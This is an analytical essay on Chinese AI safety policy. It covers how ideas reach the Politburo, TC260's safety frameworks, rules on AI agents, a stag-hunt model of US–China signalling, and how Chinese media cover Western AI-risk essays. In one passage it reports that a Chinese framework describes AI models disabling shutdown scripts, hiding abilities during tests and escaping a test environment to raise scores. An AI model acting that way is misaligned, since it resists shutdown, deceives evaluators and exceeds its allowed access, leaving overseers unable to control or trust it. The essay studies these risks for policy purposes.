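Scientists who lecture the Politburo are among the very few people who can bring a new idea to this level. Gao Wen lectured it in 2018, and Zheng Nanning briefed it in April 2025. At the Shanghai conference that July, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports. This public warning doesn't reveal what he told the Politburo three months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known voices on AI risk,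 discussed safety privately with Chinese officials at the same conference, which is about as close to this level as a foreign scientist is known to have come.

### Standards and enforcement

After the leadership approves an idea, someone has to turn it into a test that a company can pass or fail. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, does much of this work with help from companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the committee's 2025 safety framework acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei, among others. Companies can help decide how demanding a test is, though they have little chance of defying the rule itself.

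Vague wording can also make a rule useless. The 2021 regulation told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which nobody could enforce. Early on, CAC officials understood so little about the algorithms they were reviewing that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain them. The officials have since gained experience, but mostly with content, and their compliance teams concentrate on how a model answers politically sensitive questions. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, the speaker argued that the same tools, such as the registry of algorithms and the companies' safety self-assessments, could be used for frontier risks if regulators became concerned about them. But a form about training data would need new questions to show whether a model resists being switched off.

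CAICT's safety testing shows how much can be lost at this stage. CAICT designed a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". But according to the newsletter ChinAI, its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time, a useful finding that doesn't show whether any of them sought power.

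In July 2026 another centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new benchmark. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Loss of control and help with building weapons are not among the six headings, though "value alignment" might include some tests for loss of control. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's 2025 standard for generative AI, which puts political content first, also has 31. If the ministry has borrowed that list, its benchmark will mostly measure what the content regulator already cares about.

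### The swing between control and growth

The funnel explains who handles an idea but not why Beijing sometimes welcomes strict rules and sometimes weakens them. Singer and Sheehan attribute these shifts to how technologically strong the leadership feels, and they divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

In the first period, China was catching up, the science ministry was in charge, and there were few rules. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and local governments competed to subsidise the industry. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

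Around 2020, China's leadership began to feel confident enough to crack down on technology companies. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, many in the Party believed that China had caught up, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) overtook the science ministry in regulating AI by issuing rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

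ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ended that confidence just as the economy was faltering. The CAC at first carried on as before. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. The planning commission was the second of seven bodies to sign it, after the CAC. In China the order of signatures indicates rank, so the commission's place showed how far the advocates of growth had risen.

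DeepSeek's success in early 2025 began the current period. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening in reports that provincial officials had screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. China's leaders had not faced this mix of confidence about AI and worry about the economy before.

If this account is right, China's confidence in itself matters more than warnings from abroad. American restraint contributed to none of the three completed turns, but the release of ChatGPT and the chip restrictions of October 2022 both pushed Beijing towards lighter rules by making China feel weak. An American slowdown might have the opposite effect by letting China catch up and feel strong, but the stricter rules that followed could easily be aimed at controlling information rather than improving safety.

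The pattern is suggestive but rests on very few cases. Before 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so nobody can tell which of them moved policy. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that the recent easing may have come because regulators decided chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a bad answer about Taiwan does less damage to the Party than a social media post that millions see.

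The 2026 rules on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, are another difficulty. A draft came out in December 2025, and the CAC and four other agencies issued the final version in April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found the final version easier to comply with in most respects, but stricter on protecting children. The rules softened while the leadership was confident about AI. The CAC may routinely write strict drafts and soften them after consultation, regardless of how confident the leadership is.

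The cycle also explains the strictness of the rules better than their subject. Official attention to catastrophic risk grew between 2023 and early 2025, when, according to the cycle, Beijing was loosening regulation. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that international conversations were beginning to shape China's governance in those years. Foreign ideas could therefore have helped put loss of control on the agenda, even if binding rules depended on domestic confidence.

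### Which documents bind anyone

Chinese documents on AI risk differ greatly in legal force, and those that address extreme risks most directly tend to have the least.

| Document | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party instruction to officials | An oversight system for AI safety |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party instruction to officials | Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
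| Safety frameworks, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Countermeasures matched to each type of risk |
| Frontier risk report, September 2026 | Recommendations | Testing before deployment, monitoring and verification |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines | The ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Registration, security assessment and control of content |
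| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Binding | Safeguards for users, especially children |
| General AI law | Not passed | Still under study |

The Third Plenum told officials to build an oversight system but didn't specify what kind. Singer and Sheehan note that months passed without a clear sign of a government-linked safety institution. The Politburo's 2025 session, which gave a general instruction to prepare for emergencies, seems to have had a quicker effect, since TC260 published guidelines that September on how to classify, grade and respond to AI emergencies. The guidelines cover the kinds of incident that officials already knew, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that they don't explicitly address frontier risks.

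TC260's safety frameworks go furthest in describing loss of control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee said in the 2024 version that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. In the 2025 version, the committee added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

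The 2025 framework also covered terrorists who use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". It acknowledged that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed little more than better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer judged that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

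They also concluded that the 2025 version was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers rather than foreigners, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later. This makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech at Davos. But the frameworks also have a diplomatic use. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about warnings from the American AI industry in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman mentioned the new version released the day before.

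That new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), contains the strongest warnings of the three. Its preface describes AI as beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. A box describes, without naming companies, models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The framework's principles call for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, but they also make innovation and development the "first priority".

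Framework 3.0 also lists export controls as a safety risk, because countries that hold a technological monopoly can cut off China's supply of chips and software. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a CAC official, gave a similar list of five main challenges, including "technological hegemony", two weeks before the framework came out. TC260's definition therefore lets an official pursue AI safety by making China less dependent on American chips, which is a problem for anyone hoping that safety will slow development.

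The frontier risk report of September 2026 comes closer to what Western safety researchers worry about. It covers attacks on power, transport and health systems, and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Shortly before Chinese and American leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Samm Sacks, a fellow at the American think tank New America, wrote that a reader could mistake the report for an American or European memo. Sacks links it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a connection that gives it some weight, but its recommendations are not binding.

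Guidance can become binding quickly in China. Four months after the 2024 framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the 2025 framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Labelling was an easier case because regulators had required it for synthetic content since 2022, and because checking for a label is much easier than checking whether people can still control a model.

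Binding rules change what companies do. When Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with the rules on AI companions, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores. Complying with the 2023 rules has become part of normal business. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The courts may add pressure too. Sacks reports that China's Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, although a court can act only after the harm is done.

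The general AI law was supposed to bring all this together. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and Sheehan expected one by the end of 2024, but Beijing postponed it when its priority shifted to growth. According to Concordia AI, the government prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the cybersecurity law, whose revision created no new binding duties for developers. The general law was still at the research stage in August 2026, when a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

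### "Always under human control"

The AI safety idea that has spread most widely in China is that people should keep control of AI. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee, under Xue Lan, put the phrase "always under human control" into its ethics norms, which also held people ultimately responsible for what AI systems do. The norms came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so the American warnings that followed its release can't have been the source.

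The phrase appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Sheehan doesn't establish who put it there. It may have been Xue's committee, or officials preparing for Britain's AI safety summit a few weeks later may have wanted a phrase that foreigners would recognise.

The phrase then passed back down from Xi to the standards committee, TC260, which wrote its first safety framework to carry out his initiative. In the second framework, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle and added an appendix calling for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Xi said again at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and two months later TC260 repeated his words almost exactly in its third framework.

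In those five years the phrase did not lead to any binding requirement that developers show people can control their most capable models. The binding rules in force cover content, labels, registration and the treatment of users. The draft rules on AI companions included a more modest form of human control, requiring a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final version replaced this with a softer duty. Keeping staff ready to step into conversations costs money, and if that was too much to ask, a requirement to hold back a valuable model would meet much stronger resistance.

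This is most likely to change in the rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters describes these points as requirements, but it also calls the document guidelines, and an instruction to improve is hard to enforce. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a later version of the Reuters report. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard.

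Framework 3.0 gives an idea of what the standard might contain. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, under the framework's appendix on agents, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when retiring it. These measures would limit the damage from a badly supervised agent, but they would do less about the models described in TC260's box, which hid their abilities from testers or broke through the limits on their access. Catching such behavior requires testing the models themselves before anyone deploys them.

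Whether the standard includes such tests depends partly on who writes it. TC260 put agent safety among its priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* also reports that Zhou Bowen, the safety-minded head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new group. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs' institutions have long experience of networks, crime and computer security, and Zhou will have to persuade the vice-chairs that a model can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

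## How an American signal could change a Chinese debate

At an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, foreign pressure helped officials in several governments win arguments they had been losing at home. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more to revive the world economy, and the Germans complained that Americans imported too much oil. All three governments made concessions. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) found that a powerful minority in each government already favoured what the foreigners wanted. In Germany, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry wanted more spending, but the finance ministry, the bankers and a coalition partner opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt looked reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. Japan's finance ministry lost the same argument, and one of its insiders attributed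 the outcome to 70 percent foreign pressure and 30 percent internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

Putnam describes such politics as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreigners at one table and with their own ministries, parties and interest groups at another. He uses the term "reverberation" for foreign pressure that tips the balance at the domestic table. He concludes that the pressure would have failed without the minorities and that they would very probably have lost without it, though he admits that this last claim is hard to prove.

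China's safety advocates are a minority of this kind, but the comparison is otherwise weaker. The governments at Bonn were allies, and each got something in return for its concession, whereas an American safety law would come from a rival and offer Beijing nothing in exchange. Putnam expects reverberation more often between countries with close relations, and more often over economics than over military matters. Milne (2011) used archival research in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* to challenge his two-level theory, and Darnton (2020) presents an attempt at public diplomacy in Cold War South America as a cautionary case in *Public Diplomacy and International Conflict Resolution*.

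### Four ways a signal could help

A signal could reassure Chinese leaders that caution would not mean losing. They might need that reassurance because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, as Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. An American laboratory that speeds up for fear of China gives Chinese laboratories a reason to speed up too, even if both countries would rather go slowly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could convince it that it must.

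What America intends to do with AI may matter to Beijing as much as how fast America builds it. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese leaders would have more "breathing room" for precautions if they believed that Washington would not use AI to undermine their authority. If they thought American AI threatened the Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. But reassurance works only if Chinese leaders would rather have both countries be careful than for China to race ahead alone. Leaders who would rather win would welcome American restraint and keep racing.

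American alarm could also be evidence about the technology itself. The companies with the most capable models are likely to see new dangers first, and people in Beijing who are unsure about the risk may give weight to what those companies find. Putnam thinks that when an issue is very uncertain, a foreign message can win over people who haven't made up their minds and encourage those who are losing the argument at home. One German who came round late to the spending plan said that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had supported it in the end. This impressed him because he would have expected the bank to object.

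A warning from an American AI company persuades in the same way if the company seems to lose something by giving it. A company that calls its model dangerous but sells it anyway may only be advertising the model's power, whereas withdrawing the model means giving up revenue. Chinese researchers can also repeat a published experiment on their own models, which requires much less trust in Americans. This route works only if Chinese systems share the danger. If American models misbehave and Chinese ones don't, officials could reasonably conclude that loss of control is an American problem.

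Talks between governments could help in a third way, by creating a need for counterparts. If Washington sends AI safety experts to an official meeting, Beijing has to find someone to sit opposite them, and a Chinese scientist who gets that seat gains status and perhaps a staff. Putnam observes that negotiators want their counterparts to be popular at home, because a popular leader can more easily get a deal accepted. He is writing about heads of government, so applying the idea to scientists is a modest stretch. The scientist would still need a way to reach the officials who write the rules, and the talks would have to last long enough for a temporary seat to become a permanent post. Beijing would also have to choose to send a scientist, and its delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks leaned towards diplomats.

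The fourth route is imitation of institutions and methods. A Chinese official who wants a centre for testing dangerous models can argue for it more easily if the United States already runs one, because that shows the idea is practical. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They expect that if one country found a way to make AI reliably follow human intentions and shared it, others would probably adopt it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence.

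Imitation works best for measures that a country would want even if it were trying to beat its rivals. A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make the weapon less powerful, but a rule that delays a new AI model by six months clearly slows a country down. Chinese officials are therefore more likely to copy American tests and tools than an American slowdown. Such copying could make Chinese AI safer without strengthening the safety advocates, and it could even weaken their case for more Chinese spending on safety research.

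### Three ways it could backfire

American support could make safety advocates look like foreign agents. Putnam says foreign pressure is more likely to produce a backlash when people regard its source as an adversary. He thinks backlash is probably less common than helpful pressure, because governments tend to hold back when they expect to do harm. This is less reassuring in China's case, because his main examples involve allies and nobody coordinates what American companies, foundations and senators say about China. China's Minister of State Security has already warned of "hostile forces" and of foreign agencies that use AI to collect secrets. Given such warnings, a rival can easily discredit a Chinese scientist whose argument matches Washington's.

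Outside support is most dangerous when it takes the form of money. If an American foundation gave millions of dollars to start AI safety groups at Chinese universities, security officials could reasonably see this as a foreign attempt to influence a strategic industry. They might then treat the whole subject as suspect. That would hurt even researchers who had never taken foreign money, and leave safety advocates worse off than if the foundation had done nothing.

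Some contact is still possible despite this objection. Scientists who work together as equals run less risk, because the Chinese side can show what it contributed and what it learned. Zeng Yi's report with a Cambridge scholar reached a conference organised by China's internet regulator. Advocates can also point to the Chinese origins of their ideas. Xue Lan's committee, for example, used the phrase "always under human control" before ChatGPT existed. An American law that applies only to American companies is safer still, since nobody in China has to accept anything from an American or publicly agree with one.

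American restraint can also help China catch up, which gives China's development-first camp an argument for going faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument from the American side in 2024, saying that the United States should race to build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety. If he is right, a country that shows restraint early has less of a lead to use when the danger is greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he doesn't explain how Washington would get China to accept its safety rules without a war, and that he assumes America would use its lead for safety. These objections weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that China would pass up the chance to catch up.

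Finally, Chinese officials may suspect that the signal is a trick by Washington to slow everyone else down while American laboratories carry on in secret. This suspicion is hard to disprove because AI progress is harder to count than missiles or planes. A company can announce that it has stopped a training run, but foreigners have no reliable way to check that it hasn't started another. An official who thinks America has more reason to urge caution if it is racing than if it isn't will see each new appeal as further evidence of bad faith.

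### How much a signal has to prove

A simple model shows how much a signal would have to change Chinese beliefs. Suppose China and the United States each choose between caution and racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and represent how much China values each outcome.

| | United States is cautious | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China is cautious** | 4 | 0 |
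| **China races** | 3 | 2 |

China most prefers joint caution and least prefers being cautious alone. Jervis uses the same ranking for the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. If a hunter admits to doubts, the others have more reason to leave.

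Let *p* be the chance, in China's view, that the United States will be cautious. If China is cautious, it can expect 4 × *p*, since it gets 4 when the United States is cautious and nothing when it isn't. If China races, it can expect 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. Caution is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be above 2/3. China will therefore race if it thinks American caution is only somewhat more likely than not, even though it likes joint caution best.

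Suppose China starts with *p* at 0.4. Caution is then worth 1.6 and racing 2.4, so China races. Now an American official makes a speech about the dangers of AI. Speeches are cheap, so a cautious United States would make one with probability 0.9, and a racing United States, which also wants to look responsible, would make one with probability 0.6. To update its belief, China compares the two ways in which it could have heard the speech:

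- the United States is cautious and makes the speech: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36;
- the United States is racing and makes the speech: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The two are equally likely, so *p* rises to 0.5. That isn't enough, and China still races.

An act that is harder for a racing United States to take, such as passing a strict safety law, gives a different result. Suppose a cautious United States would pass the law with probability 0.5, and a racing one with probability 0.1. The two products are now 0.20 and 0.06, and *p* rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.77. Caution is then worth 3.08 to China and racing 2.77, so China chooses caution.

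The law is persuasive because a cautious America is five times as likely as a racing one to pass it. For the speech, the ratio is only 1.5. A signal needs a ratio above 3 to raise *p* from 0.4 to above 2/3. Kydd's more general theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) leads to a similar conclusion, that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Players in a laboratory have far less to lose than governments do, so the experiments can't show how large those effects would be between Washington and Beijing.

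Even an expensive signal is weak evidence of caution if a country racing to develop AI would lose no more by sending it than a cautious country would. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States could show good intentions by paying to repair security flaws in software used worldwide. The repairs would be useful, but the United States would want them even if it were racing, because its own companies run the same software. A law that slows down careless developers is better evidence, because a government that wants to race would lose time by passing it, while one that wants caution anyway would give up little.

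The costs of a signal can also come at different times. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes leaders who sink costs, by taking a loss up front, from leaders who tie their hands, by making a commitment that their own public would punish them for breaking. A company sinks a cost when it shelves a finished model, while a president who promises to enforce a safety law ties his hands only to the extent that voters care about the promise.

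American promises have a particular weakness because, as Jervis points out, leaders can't bind their successors. Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* summarises research by Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown, who found that growing polarisation in the United States undermines foreign confidence in its commitments abroad, including its nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power. If a company has already lost revenue by withholding a model, that loss doesn't depend on the next election, although the company can always release the model later.

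Chinese officials can learn more from the absence of easily made statements than from their presence. If a cautious America almost always talks about safety, its silence suggests that it is racing. With the same numbers, silence lowers *p* from 0.4 to about 0.14. A speech that seems to be a trick also lowers *p*. If Chinese officials think that a racing America would make the speech with probability 0.9 and a cautious one with probability 0.6, hearing it lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.31. Two officials who disagree about which America is more likely to make the speech can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it, and both can be reasoning correctly.

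The safety law's effect also depends on China's initial belief. If *p* starts at 0.2, the law raises it only to 0.56, and China keeps racing. The law is enough to stop China from racing only if *p* starts above about 0.29. A single act is therefore least likely to reassure the countries that most need reassurance.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this problem in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. In his plan, known as graduated reciprocation, one side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, and takes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. It always keeps enough strength to defend itself, and no single step is large enough to do it serious harm if the other side takes advantage.

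In the model, three speeches could raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.69, just above the threshold, but only if each one gave China new evidence. In practice, a government willing to bluff in one speech will bluff in the next two. Osgood's steps would therefore need to differ from one another and become increasingly hard for an insincere government to keep up.

### When no reassurance is enough

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to China instead of 3, because it expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Caution would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if China were certain that the United States would be cautious, it would get 4 from caution and 5 from racing. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so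 no signal about American intentions can change China's choice.

Whether an American signal is useless or harmful also depends on how much racing alone is worth. If it is worth 5, raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.77 reduces racing's advantage over caution from 1.6 to 1.23, but racing is still the better choice. If it is worth 7, the same change increases the advantage from 2.4 to 2.77. A believable signal makes racing more attractive whenever racing alone is worth more than 6. In that case, the development-first camp can accept that the United States has slowed down and argue that China should hurry for that very reason.

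How much China would gain from racing alone depends partly on whether the two countries expect to keep competing afterward. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt if the two sides expect to play it indefinitely, since each can punish the other later for racing. This would help if racing alone gained China only a few good years for its companies, but not if the first country to build superintelligence could stop its rival from ever catching up, because the rival could not punish it later. American claims that AI will decide which country dominates the world therefore make the American case for joint caution harder for Beijing to believe.

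Evidence of the danger can make China more cautious even where reassurance fails, because it lowers what China expects to gain from racing. In the first set of numbers, if Chinese leaders became convinced that they could lose control of their own AI by racing, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3, and racing together 1 instead of 2. The threshold would then fall from 2/3 to 1/3. China's initial belief of 0.4 is already above 1/3, so it would choose caution without any reassurance about the United States. The same reasoning applies when the prize for winning is 5, though the evidence would have to be stronger. An American company may therefore do more to encourage Chinese caution by publishing a convincing experiment on this danger than by promising to slow down.

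China would also need less reassurance if being cautious alone did it less harm. Jervis thinks the main driver of the security dilemma is the fear that others will exploit one's restraint. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. If being cautious alone were worth 1 to China instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2. Quick copying of American models could have this effect, since a country that can catch up in a few months risks less by pausing. Washington has good commercial and military reasons to make copying harder, but if it succeeded, caution would become riskier for China.

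These results depend on a very simple game. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements. The game above leaves out enforcement. It also treats caution as a single choice, although a country can test its models carefully and still train them as fast as it can.

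### What a single decision-maker leaves out

For a question about Chinese politics, the model's largest simplification is that it treats China as a single decision-maker. Putnam says that scholars should write "the state, they" instead of "the state, it", because top officials disagree about what the national interest requires. The claim about American signals depends on such disagreements, which the model can't represent.

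Three hypothetical officials show the difference. The first has the values in the table and starts with *p* at 0.4. The second has the same values but trusts Washington less and starts at 0.2. The third starts at 0.4 but values racing alone at 5. After the American safety law, only the first official prefers caution. That changes nothing if policy needs a majority, but it might change a good deal if the first official is drafting a standard on AI agents.

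Putnam advises negotiators to aim concessions at undecided people, since committed friends and opponents won't change sides. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi already think AI is dangerous, so a signal has to move someone like a regulator who takes the risk seriously but doesn't want to be blamed for slowing the economy. That regulator may care less about American intentions than about whether Chinese companies can afford a new test.

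A signal can also help people who don't believe it. One of Schmidt's aides privately called an argument the chancellor had drawn from a summit statement "not intellectually valid, but politically useful." A Chinese official who already wants stricter testing could likewise use an American law as an excuse to reopen a question that colleagues thought they had settled. Xi needs such an excuse less than Schmidt did, because no coalition partner can block him. Lower-ranking officials might need one, but citing a rival country could easily count against them.

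The options that officials present to their leaders also matter. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A Chinese memo on AI could likewise leave out joint caution if everyone involved assumed that the United States would race. An American signal might help just by getting that option onto the list, even if nobody yet thought it likely, though whether it was listed would depend on who wrote the memo.

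The United States isn't a single sender either. Congress might pass a safety law in the same month that the president promises to win the race. Suppose a cautious America would make such a promise with probability 0.3 and a racing one with probability 0.9. If China treats the law and the promise as separate pieces of evidence, its belief that America is cautious ends up at about 0.53. That is too low for China to choose caution, although the law alone would have been enough. An official in Beijing would also have to decide whether Congress or the president spoke for the country, and each camp in the Chinese debate could quote the one that supported its position.

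American officials would find it hard to account for all this in advance. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries, and that most of the Americans didn't understand Schmidt's strategy. West Germany was an ally with open elections and a free press. Anyone in Washington who wants to aim a signal at undecided officials in Beijing has much less information to work with.

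## How American warnings are read in China

American warnings about advanced AI reach a large audience in China, often after an editor has taken out the parts about China. The best evidence comes from a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, who collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and online discussions about four Western essays and reported the results in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years, but they treat China differently:

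- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, wants the United States to stay dominant through a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China.
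- *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Dario Amodei published in January 2026, sets out the main dangers of powerful AI and names the Chinese Communist Party as one source of them.

### What the Chinese coverage said

Of the 61 sources, 85 percent were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they described. The study describes the coverage as a whole as "serious, sympathetic engagement". That claim is slightly stronger than the figure supports, since a journalist can summarise an argument faithfully without believing it. But some of the coverage was plainly warm. AI Era, an account on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of export controls on chips for China. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, one user compared humanity to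 passengers in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front is already over the cliff.

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The author estimates that total readership probably passed one million for *AI 2027* and for Amodei's essay, and was in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. These figures are rough because one person can account for several views.

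Some readers were interested in these warnings for reasons unrelated to safety. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between the two governments, got only six articles, while *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay got more than 20 each.

### What editors leave out

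Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The figure was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, or about 13 sources against four, out of a little over 20 for each. The samples are small, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference. *AI 2027* tells the story of a race, so it is hard to summarise without mentioning competition, whereas Amodei's list of dangers still makes sense without China.

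Some edits targeted specific references to the Party or China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat but kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI. A Chinese headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". AI Era removed everything about China from the timeline in *AI 2027*.

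AI Frontiers attributes most of these cuts to contributors and editors rather than government orders, because the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some sources did discuss China openly. Editors may also think their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. Both explanations are plausible but hard to separate, since an editor would know without being told that a paragraph calling the Party a threat to the world could cause trouble.

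Because of the cuts, many Chinese readers saw a warning about technology without the hostility to their government, so the 85 percent figure doesn't show that they would have responded as calmly to the whole essay. The cuts can also change the warning itself. In *AI 2027*, people take risks with their systems in large part because of the race. A reader who never learns about the race could easily conclude that loss of control is a technical problem for careless American companies. Officials and specialists who read the originals get a different message than most of the public does.

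### Readers and policy

The study suggests one way this coverage could affect policy. In Sheehan's policy funnel, foreign ideas enter through public and expert debate, so writers for AI Era and similar outlets may influence officials and important employees of Chinese AI companies.

This is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't trace any rule or company decision back to an article about one of the essays. That would require starting from finished rules and working backward, as Sheehan did. The coverage also had little connection to the state, although The Paper, a state media outlet, carried two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. One reader on a drafting committee could affect policy more than a million views from engineers, investors and students.

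The author also argues, more modestly, that Chinese developers who have read about loss of control are less likely to build advanced systems without knowing the risk. This argument doesn't depend on a change in policy, and it is probably right. However, developers can know about the danger and still decide to hurry.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

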